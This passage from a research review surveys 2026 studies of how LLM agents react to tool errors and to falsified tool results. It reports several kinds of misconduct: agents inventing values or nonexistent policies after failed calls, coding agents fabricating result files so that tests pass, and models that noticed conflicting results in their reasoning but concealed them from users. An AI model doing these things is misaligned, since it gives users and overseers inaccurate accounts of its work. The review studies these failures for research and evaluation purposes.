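| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33%, 100% | 38%, 87% | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42%, 97% | 33%, 93% | 100%, 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32%, 92% | 23%, 98% | 100%, 100% |

When the error appeared in the tool result, five of the first six models repeated the call after at most 37% of transient errors. The same five always stopped after an unrecoverable error, but this looks more like a habit than a judgement about the error. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 0%, 2% and 100%, nearly the same as an agent that always stops. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, called again after nearly every error. It did use the error text, since it called again with the corrected value after 98% of fixable errors.

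The note contained no more information about the error than the tool result, yet it raised correct retries to at least 92% in every model. In the two smallest Qwen models, this came partly from a new tendency to call again, since Qwen2.5-7B now stopped after only 30% of unrecoverable errors. But five of the eight models made the right move after at least 87% of the errors of each kind. The three conversations in a scenario differed only in the error text, so these models must have used it to choose. With the note, Gemma 4 12B repeated the call after 95% of transient errors and stopped after every unrecoverable one, so the total variation distance between its next moves in the two cases was at least 0.95. With the error in the tool result, the same comparison gives a lower bound of only 0.12. The same model can therefore seem nearly insensitive or highly sensitive to an error message depending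 on where the message is placed.

The effect of guidance also depended on where it appeared. For transient errors, the guidance included the sentence "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." When the experimenters added the guidance to the tool result, Qwen3.5-9B's correct retries rose from 30% to 97%, but Qwen3-8B's rose only from 0% to 8% and Gemma's from 12% to 23%. When the guidance was in the note, every model made the right move after at least 98% of transient and fixable errors.

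These scores with guidance are weak evidence of whether a model can diagnose an error, because the guidance states the move that the experimenters count as correct. An agent that ignored the error and followed the added sentence would get full marks. Woo and colleagues warn that such scores measure the response to guidance and not "unaided diagnosis". The evidence about diagnosis comes from the runs without guidance.

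### Llama models that kept calling

Llama-3.1-8B did not stop after any of the 60 unrecoverable errors when the note included guidance, and in 55 of these conversations it called the same tool until it ran out of turns. Woo and colleagues then tried putting the note in a system message, which carries the developer's standing instructions, writing it as if it came from the user, and adding the sentence "Do not call any tool again." The model still did not stop in any of the 60 cases.

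Changing the structure of the conversation usually made the model stop. It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the transcript kept one failed call followed by a new user message, in 41 when the transcript contained two of its own failed calls, and in 58 when it contained three. In the much smaller models that Gumaan tested, each further failure in the transcript made the model more likely to repeat the failed call.

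A second study, with 13 open models from 3 to 70 billion parameters and new scenarios, compared five ways of delivering the error. Llama-3.1-8B stopped after 98% of unrecoverable errors when the failed call stayed in the transcript and a new user turn gave the note and guidance. It never stopped when the experimenters removed the failed call, even if they put the note in a new user turn, so the model needed both the failed call and the new turn. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of these errors with the ordinary tool result. Removing the failed call and adding guidance to the user's request reduced this rate to 2%, although the same change had helped the Qwen and Gemma models in the first study. Keeping the failed call and adding a new user turn raised it to 100%. For the remaining models, these two forms differed by at most 0.2 points on average.

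The invented scenarios may make recovery look easier than it is. Woo and colleagues also injected errors at 30 points in real sessions of Qwen Code, a coding agent, for example by reporting that a file had moved to a stated new path. With the ordinary tool result, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took the right action in about 21% of cases and Qwen3.6-27B in about 23%. With the best form of delivery, which included guidance stating the right kind of action, they reached only 55.6% and 57.8%. The scoring was lenient because the agent often made several calls at once and a response counted as correct if any of them was right.

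### Declared and silent failures in ToolMaze

Every failure in Woo and colleagues' scenarios came with an error message, but tools can also fail without one. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built the ToolMaze benchmark to vary two properties of a failure independently. A failure is either explicit, meaning the tool returns an error such as "Gateway Timeout" or "Tool Permanently Removed", or silent, meaning it returns data in the right format with wrong content, such as a negative price or the weather for another city. It is also either transient, affecting only the first call, or permanent. After a transient failure, the agent should call the tool again. After a permanent one, it should use another tool if one can do the job, and otherwise stop and report the problem.

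Zhu and colleagues generated 400 tasks with simulated tools and ran each one without a failure and with each of the four combinations. They tested nine models, from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to GPT-5.5, at temperature 1. One prompt gave ordinary instructions for using tools. The other, which they call failure-aware, warned that tools might fail or return unexpected data and advised the agent to check results, consider other tools and stop if no approach worked. The table shows the nine models' average recovery rate with the failure-aware prompt.

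| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent wrong data | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The models did best when a tool reported an error and worked on the next call. Silent failures were harder, even though Zhu and colleagues had designed the wrong data to be obvious to a careful reader. Warning the models in the prompt helped most with these silent failures. With ordinary instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71% of tasks when no tool failed and 7% when there was a silent transient failure. The failure-aware prompt raised its completion rate on silent transient failures to 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on the same failures rose from 6% to 28%.

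The results for permanent errors resemble the habits in the first study by Woo and colleagues. In some ToolMaze tasks, the agent could replace the failed tool with another, but in the simplest tasks it had no replacement and should have stopped. With ordinary instructions and an explicit permanent error, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 68% of tasks that had a single point at which it could switch tools, but passed only 5% of those that required stopping. GLM-5.1 scored 67% and 3%. None of the nine models passed more than 9% of the tasks that required stopping. They tended to keep working after an error, which works only when another route exists.

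The ordinary prompt may have caused much of this. It told the model to complete all subtasks without skipping any and never mentioned stopping, but the scoring rule failed any model that called a later tool after a permanent failure. A model that reported the broken step and finished the rest would therefore have failed for following its instructions. With the failure-aware prompt, which told the model to stop if a step was impossible, the pass rate rose from 9% to 60% for Gemini, from 5% to 39% for DeepSeek and from 6% to 21% for Claude. As in the experiments with added guidance, part of this gain comes from models obeying the added instruction.

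Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in tasks completed without failures but only 4.9 points in recovery. Six models from several developers are a weak basis for a trend, but the results suggest that larger models may not be much better than smaller ones at choosing a response that suits the error.

### What agents do after loud and quiet faults

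*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* measures separately whether an agent notices a failure, changes its next action and still finishes the task. Its 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and each trial contains at most one of four faults. Three return an explicit error: a timeout, a tool that is no longer available and a renamed parameter. The fourth returns a plausible but wrong value. The paper tests six models, one reasoning model and one standard model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.

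An agent counted as noticing an error if another language model, reading its reply, judged that it had treated the result as a problem. Agents noticed 91.6% of timeouts, 91.2% of missing tools and 91.2% of renamed parameters, but only 58.8% of wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of successful calls, so the true rate of noticing wrong values is probably lower than 58.8%. The three explicit errors have different causes and call for different responses, yet agents noticed them about equally often. The paper concludes that agents respond to the error channel more than to the content of a result. That conclusion is well supported for noticing, but the measure does not show whether agents understood which error they had received.

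Woo and colleagues report that agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in 22.2% of trials, but this figure comes from the trials with a wrong value. The share was 21.4% after a timeout, 17.6% after a renamed parameter and 12.5% after a missing tool. Most of these calls had different arguments, and agents sent three identical calls in a row in only 0.8% to 1.8% of trials.

The paper gives no comparable figure for trials without a fault, and some tasks may require several calls to the same tool. The share was highest after wrong values, where the agent had no error to react to, which suggests that many of these sequences were part of ordinary work.

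Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their standard counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups ended in the correct state about equally often. The paper calls the more frequent changes adaptive, but its measure counts any change in the tool or its arguments. After a timeout, the agent should repeat the same call, and the pooled figure doesn't show whether the extra changes came after timeouts or after errors that required a change.

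### Adding the right move automatically

Woo and colleagues also tested guidance on whole tasks from both benchmarks. They built the guidance into an inference engine, the program that runs the model, so they could add it to the conversation without changing the agent. The engine had to infer the kind of error from the wording. When it recognised one, it kept the failed call and added a note with guidance in a new user turn.

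On explicit errors in the simplest ToolMaze tasks, the engine's guidance raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two with 32 and 70 billion. Most of the smaller models' gain came from transient errors, where their pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%, compared with a rise from 48.3% to 51.0% after permanent errors. Qwen3-8B almost never retried without guidance, and its pass rate on the transient tasks rose from 3% to 43% with it.

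The gains appeared even though the engine's rules gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. When the experimenters supplied guidance that always matched the injected fault, pass rates rose by a further 16.8 points in the smaller group and 18.5 in the larger. This suggests that accurate information about the kind of error mattered more than how it was delivered, because the experimenters put this guidance in the tool result, where guidance had worked less well in the earlier studies.

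On the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the engine's guidance had no measurable effect. The score for explicit errors fell by 1.1 points in the smaller group of models and rose by 0.5 in the larger. Guidance that always matched the fault did no better, so the engine's limited ability to recognize faults can't explain the result. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not change the final state after a long series of steps. There was also little damage to repair. In the original experiment, a timeout or a renamed parameter left the final state about as close to a fault-free run as two fault-free runs were to each other. Only a missing tool clearly reduced agreement with a fault-free run, from 63.3% to 39.9%, and the engine treated that error as ambiguous and gave no guidance.

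### Invented values after undeclared failures

Stopping is right only if the agent also reports the failure truthfully. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what a model tells the user when its tool returns nothing usable. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call a tool to answer questions such as what the balance of an invented bank account was, and every call, including any retry, returned an unusable result. A larger Gemini model classed a reply as honest if it withheld the value and gave the failed result as the reason. It classed a reply as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning, or withheld the value for an invented reason, such as a nonexistent policy.

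The share of dishonest replies was 10.2% with a neutral prompt, 14.1% with a prompt telling the model to base its answer on the tool's value, and 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. Almost all of these replies presented a value. With the neutral prompt, 1.7% of replies invented a reason for withholding a value, compared with 0.1% with the second prompt. Sethi and colleagues also count a reply as fabricated if it repeats the unusable result as the answer, so the total includes replies such as "The current balance is #Zx!!", which a user would probably recognise as an error.

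The rate depended heavily on what the tool returned. These figures are for the second prompt, with 86 questions in each row.

| What the tool returned | Declared status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A record without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
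| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A response that broke off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

With this prompt, the model gave no dishonest replies when the tool declared an error. With the neutral prompt, 1.2% of its replies to declared errors were dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the declaration determines the rate almost entirely. Their data support an effect of the declaration, but the two declared errors also contained nothing that could pass for a value, while the responses with the highest rates of dishonesty had something where the value should have been. When the response broke off before the value, the model was dishonest in 3.5% of cases, even though the status was "ok". To separate the two influences, the experimenters would have to return the same "[REDACTED]" record once with the status "ok" and once with "error".

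Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction to the second prompt that required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer and specified when to choose FAILED. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Replies improved on 92 of the 688 questions and got worse on one. An instruction to verify the result, with no failure label to use, left the rate at 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues infer that the model needs a permitted alternative to answering. The instruction with the label also reduced the rate with the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, although less sharply. With CrewAI's prompt, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the questions they had set aside for this test.

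The instruction told the model to write FAILED for errors, empty results, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape, which covers most of the failures in the test. The gain therefore shows that the model can apply a description of the failures when it has one. Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score, and the experiment can't show whether the instruction also leads the model to reject good results. Most of the evidence comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three other models also fabricated more with the second prompt than with the neutral one, and an instruction to verify results reduced the fabrication rate in each, significantly in two.

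### How much the signal and the cause each decide

These results suggest that an explicit signal can determine what an agent does next, while the description of the cause has less effect. Agents noticed three explicit errors with different causes equally often, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always reported declared errors truthfully, and several of the models that received the plain error in a tool result usually responded the same way whatever the cause. A label or a sentence stating the next move changed behaviour more than the error text alone.

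The unguided notes in the first study by Woo and colleagues are the clearest evidence against a general version of this claim. Five models used the error text to choose correctly among retrying, correcting and stopping when the text was in the user's turn. This fits Xu and Wu's result that agents mostly stopped when they learned of a rate limit and carried on when they read only "Operation failed." It seems that models can often use the cause of an error, but that many small and medium-sized models don't when the error appears in its usual place, the tool result.

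The studies also disagree on whether an explicit error is enough to stop agents from inventing results. Woo and colleagues had Qwen Code fetch data from a service, write a result file and check it with tests. In one condition the service always answered with HTTP 403 and a message that a token was required, so any result file had to be fabricated. With the plain error, Qwen3-8B wrote one in two of six runs and Qwen3-32B in three of six. With guidance to tell the user, the agents reported the access problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The sample is small, but the plain error was as explicit as those in the Gemini experiment, where replies to a declared error were almost never dishonest. The coding agent had to produce a file and pass tests, while Gemini only had to answer a question. An explicit error may be enough unless reporting it conflicts with instructions to produce a result.

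The studies also disagree on whether a prompt can make agents catch undeclared failures. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* added an instruction to check each result to the prompts of two Claude Haiku 4.5 variants, which then noticed 59.6% of wrong values, compared with 60.6% without it. In ToolMaze and the Gemini experiment, instructions made a large difference. This is probably partly because the failures were different. A redacted balance or a negative price is visibly wrong, but *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* changed numbers by 20% to 60% and dropped items from lists, so the agent could find many of the errors only by comparing the result with something it already knew. The successful prompts also told the agent what to do after finding a problem, which the instruction to check did not.

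## Replacing tool results with false ones

Most of the bad results in the Gemini experiment were visibly unusable. A tool can also return a plausible but wrong result, as in ToolMaze's silent failures, so that the agent gets no sign that its action failed. Experimenters use such results to measure how much an agent relies on what a tool returns. False results don't change the behavior of an agent that ignores the tool, but an agent that uses them may carry the false content into its next action or its answer.

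### True, false and no evidence

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, agents answered questions by searching a Wikipedia-like collection of pages. In each of up to eight steps, the agent could search for a page, look something up on it or give its answer. The prompt, actions, step limit and greedy decoding were the same in every run, and only the text returned by the tool changed. With true evidence, the tool returned the page the agent had asked for. With no evidence, it returned nothing about the question, so the agent had to answer from what it had learned in training. With false evidence, which the paper calls "shuffled", it returned a paragraph from a different page in the set the benchmark supplies with each question.

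The main task was HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one page. Its F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the correct one. In FEVER, the agent judged whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to decide. A small pilot used school mathematics problems from GSM8K with a calculator. In the false condition, the calculator's whole-number results were off by about 10%, and repeating a calculation returned the same wrong value.

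| Task and model | True evidence | No evidence | False evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1), Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA (F1), Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA (F1), Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA (F1), GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| GSM8K with calculator (accuracy), Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 52.0% | 14.0% |
| FEVER (accuracy), Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
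| FEVER (accuracy), Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 42.5% | 3.1% |

The middle column, which gives scores without evidence, separates the loss of true evidence from the harm done by false evidence. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with true evidence, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with false evidence. Losing the true evidence therefore accounts for 22.5 points of the 40.1-point drop, and the false evidence accounts for the other 17.6. For GPT-4o, true evidence raised the score without evidence by 13.1 points, and false evidence lowered it by 49.9.

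The control has to use the same loop, because a comparison with a model answering from a plain prompt would also include the effects of the prompt and the available actions. The claim of harm is weak on HotpotQA, where Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.9 without evidence, so false evidence could hardly lower its score. The harm is clear on FEVER, where the model got 42.5% right without evidence.

A poor search tool doesn't explain the result either. When the experimenters used a search tool that could return the pages containing the answer, Qwen2.5-7B's score with true evidence rose to 54.9, while its scores without evidence and with false evidence stayed at 22.6 and 4.8.

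The harm on HotpotQA may come from agents running out of steps rather than believing something false. The shuffled paragraphs were genuine text about the wrong subject, so they often contained no wrong answer to copy. With this evidence, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, which the experimenters describe as floundering. An agent that keeps searching until its steps run out may never give the answer it already knew. Something similar may have happened on FEVER, where the agents were right far less often than the third of the time expected from picking one of the three labels at random. They may have run out of steps or answered that the evidence leaves the claim open, which is sensible when the evidence is about something else. The accuracy figures do not separate these cases. The calculator pilot is easier to interpret because each false result was a number that the agent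 could use in its answer.

### Errors that later evidence can correct

The experimenters also restricted the search to pages on related topics that HotpotQA includes as decoys. This is closer to what a real search engine does when it misinterprets a query. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, about five points more than with shuffled paragraphs but well below the 22.3 it scored without evidence.

In another condition, only the first search led to a decoy and every later search worked normally. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, close to the 44.8 it scored with true evidence throughout. The agent may have recovered without rejecting the first page. The decoy didn't contain the answer, so the agent still needed to search, and its later searches found the right pages.

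This recovery is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. In a separate comparison, falsifying only the first search result accounted for a large share of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss, while GPT-4o withstood one false result and failed only when the false results continued. That comparison used a different score, the share of answers that mostly overlapped with the correct one, and may have used a different kind of false text.

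In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, too, a single wrong value did no clear damage to the final state of the environment. But the experimenters changed only what the agent read, not the environment itself, so the final state could differ only if the agent used the wrong value in a later action.

### Warnings and repeated queries

*Don't Blindly Trust It* tested two simple remedies on HotpotQA, with 30%, 50% or 70% of the tool results false. The first, a prompt warning the agent that the tool might be unreliable, raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score by 2.9 to 5.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 1.4 to 4.6.

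The second remedy was a filter outside the model. For each query, the program drew two results independently and passed one to the agent only if the two shared enough words. Otherwise the agent received a message that there were no results. The table shows the effect on the F1 score.

| Share of results that were false | Results the filter accepted | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | +0.5 | −1.7 |
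| 50% | 23% | +3.6 | −3.3 |
| 70% | 8% | +5.9 | −4.8 |

The filter never let a false result through, but it harmed Llama. The acceptance rates suggest that it also discarded true results whenever the other draw was false. A filter that accepted a result only when both draws were true would accept 49%, 25% and 9%, almost exactly the observed rates. At the highest rate of corruption, this left the agent with almost no evidence. Qwen can answer some questions without evidence, but Llama can answer very few.

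The experimenters then divided the questions by whether Qwen had answered them correctly without evidence. When 70% of results were false, the filter raised the model's success rate by 50 points on the 60 questions Qwen had answered correctly and lowered it by 5.4 points on the other 240. The experimenters conclude that rejecting bad evidence helps only as much as the agent's own knowledge allows. This is plausible, but dividing the questions this way almost guarantees the pattern, because the filter put Qwen back in nearly the same position as when it answered without evidence.

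### Planting a specific wrong answer

If a false result contains a particular wrong answer, experimenters can check whether the agent repeats it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 models and three tools in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They measured the adoption rate, the share of runs in which the agent received the false content and used it in its final answer. They also measured the override rate, the adoption rate on items that the model usually got right without the tool.

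Each tool had its own task, and the false content varied in plausibility:

- **Web search.** The agent answered 418 factual questions. A language model rewrote the search results so that they supported a wrong answer. The wrong answer was either a value that was once correct or easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor, or an invented value, such as "Teslan Fengrave", or the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11".
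- **Sub-agent.** The agent asked another language model for summaries of papers and novels. The experimenters replaced a main claim with a false one, for example by describing the Transformer, the design behind most language models, as based on convolution rather than attention. In a milder version, they kept the true claims and added a false one.
- **Code executor.** The agent solved 300 arithmetic problems by running Python. The experimenters multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor, which was between 1.01 and 2 in the plausible version and much larger in the implausible one. In half of the problems they also reversed the sign.

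The table gives adoption rates for the most plausible false content in web search, for replaced claims in summaries and for the smaller numerical errors.

| Model | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 75.7% | 38.6% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 57.7% | 35.5% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.9% | 42.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 63.1% | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 41.1% | 36.4% | 8.3% |
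| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.0% | 45.4% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 22.5% | 20.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 78.9% | 61.4% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.0% | 23.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.4% | 40.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.2% | 28.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.4% | 54.9% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.4% | 49.0% | 48.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.7% | 49.9% | 4.9% |
| Average | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |

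No model resisted false results from all three tools. Muse Glimmer almost never repeated a false calculation, but it repeated two in three false search answers. The false result often replaced an answer that the model could have given by itself, with average override rates of 56.4% for search, 26.8% for summaries and 33.5% for code. Yang and colleagues also ran the search task on 90 questions with four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the plausible wrong answer in 49% to 59% of the runs in which they saw it, and their override rates were 33% to 40%.

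Agents adopted false content less often when it was less plausible. In web search, the average adoption rate fell from 68.0% for a plausible wrong answer to 36.9% for an invented one and 12.6% for the answer to an unrelated question. In the code executor, agents adopted 56.3% of the smaller numerical errors when the sign was right and 14.7% when it was reversed. They also adopted 13.0% of false sums and 57.1% of false logarithms, presumably because sums are easier to estimate. These differences show that agents compare results with their own expectations, though they often adopt false results anyway.

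For six of the models, Yang and colleagues also varied whether the false content appeared as a tool result, as something the user had found, or under a heading that marked it as context.

| Task | Tool result | From the user | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code executor | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The models followed a false calculation when it came from the code executor but almost never when the user stated the same number. Woo and colleagues found a similarly large effect of position with error messages. In the arithmetic task, the instructions for the tool runs included "use the tool to solve the problem", so some of the difference may come from the models following that instruction. Yang and colleagues note that the conditions differed in tool access as well as presentation.

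### Extra calls and doubts that stay in the reasoning

Agents often made more tool calls when the results were false than when they were true. The increase was largest for the code executor, where nearly every model made more calls. An agent that always checks its results would make the same number of calls in both conditions, so the agents that made more must have responded to something in the false results.

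The final reasoning of two models is more direct evidence of doubt. Yang and colleagues looked at runs in which the thinking versions of Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B repeated a false calculation. The reasoning mentioned a conflict or problem with the result in 88% of these runs for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, and it included the correct value in 73% and 64%. The smaller model never warned the user in these runs, and the larger one did so in 7%. Across all 14 models, about 4% of answers that repeated false search results or calculations included a warning, and more than half of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer.

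The 88% and 96% probably overstate the models' doubt, because the label also covers remarks about formatting and rounding. A model can also mention the correct value without believing it. More importantly, the analysis includes only runs in which the agent repeated the false result. Qwen3-235B with thinking repeated it in only 19% of its arithmetic runs with the smaller errors. Its doubts may have led it to reject the result in many of the other runs, so these figures don't measure how often doubt changes the answer.

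When an agent checked a result, it often got the same falsehood again. The experimenters rewrote search results to support the same wrong answer and removed the right one. The factor in the code executor stayed the same within each problem, so an agent that reran a calculation would have seen the same wrong number. An agent may therefore have acted on its doubt and then wrongly accepted the result. Printing the number 1 would have revealed the fault in the code executor, because the factor applied to every printed number. The call counts don't show how many agents tried something like this.

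Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, separate checking from its result more carefully. Their agents analysed small tables of data, and a program between the tool and the agent changed some results but left the tables intact, so the agent could always look at the rows again. For example, a tool reported that Store A had the highest revenue when the table showed Store B did. In three agent frameworks using a GPT model, false results reduced the share of 118 tasks solved from 99% to 67%, from 98% to 59% and from 92% to 66%.

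Tao and Yin counted a check only if the agent made a new, relevant tool call after the false result, and they recorded separately whether the final answer was still the false one. When only the first result was false, a complete second attempt at the task helped even without an instruction to verify, because the second attempt could obtain true results. Without this control, researchers would have credited the gain to verification. When later results could be false too, agents sometimes checked and still gave the false answer. Extra calls are therefore weak evidence that an agent successfully questioned a false result, unless the experimenter also knows what the calls returned.

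Uncertain wording is not a reliable sign that an agent will succeed either. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Qwen2.5-7B used more hedging words in the first step of runs that later failed. This doesn't show that hedging made things worse, because false evidence may have caused both the hedging and the failure.

Telling agents how to handle conflicts between tool results and their own knowledge had a moderate effect. When Yang and colleagues told six models to compare the two, the adoption rate fell from 75.4% to 67.6% in web search and from 40.2% to 31.2% in the code executor. The instruction also lowered accuracy with true search results from 94.2% to 90.9%, so the models rejected some good evidence too. An instruction to run a different kind of check lowered adoption to 70.0% in web search and 30.4% in the code executor, and left accuracy almost unchanged. Adoption was still 70.3% when each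 search result was labelled unreliable and the models were told to consider the label.

### The broken calculator of 2024

Earlier models showed the same gap between noticing a false result and overriding it. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator. The output had a wrong digit, the wrong magnitude or the wrong sign. Some models did far worse with this output than without a calculator, often copying the wrong number and inventing a justification for it.

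In a second test, Sun and colleagues asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's output. Half of the outputs were correct, so a model that guessed would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the results for prompts that did not mention possible errors or ask for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Correct answers with a broken calculator | Correct decisions to accept or reject |
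|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 16% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 79% |
| Command-R+ | 57% | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 84% | 92% |

GPT-3.5 could usually tell whether an output was wrong, but it rarely gave the right answer when given a wrong one. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the second test included correct outputs and its question implied that the calculator might be wrong. The larger models also rejected most false outputs on problems they could not solve. A model can therefore notice an error without knowing the right answer.

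Warnings helped much more here than on HotpotQA. When the models reasoned step by step, a sentence saying that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. These models could do much of the arithmetic themselves, so they could still do well once they stopped trusting the calculator. This fits the later finding that a remedy is limited by what the agent can do without the tool.

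The models in *Tools Fail* weren't full agents, since the prompt already contained the calculator's output and they couldn't call the tool again. The studies from 2026 let models choose their own calls, so experimenters can see whether a false result leads to a check and whether the check helps. They also improve the baseline. Sun and colleagues compared the broken calculator with the best of several prompts without a tool, which mixes the effect of the false result with the effect of the prompt. *Don't Blindly Trust It* avoids this by keeping the loop fixed. The override rate adds a comparison on the individual problems a model can solve. In the reasoning traces, some models still mention the right value before giving the wrong one.

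### When following the tool is reasonable

A model that adopts a false result is not necessarily making a mistake in judgement. Tools exist to supply what the model doesn't know, and most of them are right most of the time. Suppose a tool is right with probability t and the model's own answer is right with probability m, that their errors are independent, and that two wrong answers always differ. When the tool and the model disagree, the tool is right with probability

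t(1 − m) / (1 − tm)

The 14 models answered about 55% of the search questions correctly without the tool. If a search tool is normally right 95% of the time, it is right in about 90% of the cases where it and the model disagree. The models answered about 85% of the arithmetic questions correctly by themselves, so a code executor that is right 99.9% of the time would be right in about 99% of disagreements. An agent that always followed these tools would do better than one that always followed its own answer.

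The override rate counts only the items that the model had answered correctly. The agent doesn't know which items these are, so the rate makes its reliance on tools look less reasonable than it is. The web search questions also included facts that change, and the prompt gave the date as April 2026, so an agent should expect some of its knowledge to be out of date. The agents did rely on search more for fast-changing facts, adopting 76.6% of plausible false answers about them, compared with 59.7% for facts that never change.

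In one test by Yang and colleagues, agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents that they could read only through a sub-agent's report. When the report was false on the decisive point, the agents chose the wrong answer it supported in 94.7% of cases. Without the report, they were right 40.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Because the agents could not check the report against the documents, following it was sensible, and following it less often would not have shown better judgement.

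This defence doesn't cover every case. A person's name can't be "11", and the remainder after dividing two positive numbers can't be negative, yet agents sometimes adopted such results. The defence also doesn't justify concealing a known conflict. An agent that has calculated a different value can give the tool's number and mention the discrepancy, but agents rarely did. Agents should also adjust their reliance on a tool as evidence accumulates, and a single question gives them little opportunity to learn that it is unreliable. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) treats this as a calibration problem, in which the right amount of reliance depends on a partner's record and how much of the task remains. It notes that an agent can become more cautious after a partner's failure and still choose a safeguard that costs more than it should.

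### What adoption shows about the agent

When an agent gives a false answer that only the tool had supplied, its behaviour must depend on the content of the result. This rules out the rote agent and the failure-triggered agent from the port-number example, because neither uses anything in a result beyond whether the call failed. But the obedient agent would also repeat the false answer, since copying a value requires no belief about how the tool works or why it might be wrong.

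Rejecting a false result doesn't prove such a belief either. A model can reject a negative remainder because the number looks wrong, without any idea whether the cause is its own code, the tool or the way it read the question. In most of these experiments, the tool also reported success, so the agent had no failed action to explain. They therefore show more about trust in information than about how an agent responds to an obstacle. To study the response to an obstacle, experimenters have to falsify the report that an action failed or the reason given for the failure.

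Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of three models just after the first calculation came back. It almost perfectly distinguished true results that the model accepted from false results that it accepted. The models may therefore register that something is wrong before they repeat a false result. However, the false results came from multiplying or dividing by an arbitrary factor, so the classifier could have learned visible differences, such as more digits or an unusual size, without the model representing an error. When the experimenters pushed the activations slightly in the direction associated with false results, Qwen3-30B repeated fewer false calculations (45% instead of 58%) and got 29% of the problems right instead of 23%. The same push lowered Gemma 4 31B's accuracy from 17% to 7%.

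## Misreporting whether or why an action failed

False search results and calculations mislead an agent about the answer to its task. An experimenter can also mislead the agent about its own action by misreporting whether or why that action failed. Few experiments do this, and most of them put the false explanation in the task description, not in the error message.

### Inverted reports in a mechanical puzzle

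Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, gave language models a lockbox puzzle. The box is a wooden panel with four moving parts, called joints, each with two possible positions. Whether a joint can move depends on the positions of the others, and the agent can discover these dependencies only by trying to move the joints. The agent has at most 20 actions to open the box, which it does by moving the leftmost joint.

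In the first experiment, OpenAI's o1 named a joint, a robot arm tried to move it, and o1 then received a new view of the panel as a photograph, a photograph with depth information or an exact written list of the joints' positions. It opened the box in eight of ten trials with each kind of view. It was fastest with plain photographs, where all eight successes came within 11 actions, and slowest with the exact list, where they took up to 15. It misread the result of its action in about 22% of steps with photographs, 27% with depth and 5% with the exact list. Zenkri and Brock suspected that the misreadings had helped, but ten trials per view are weak evidence for this, and the view with the most misreadings was not the fastest.

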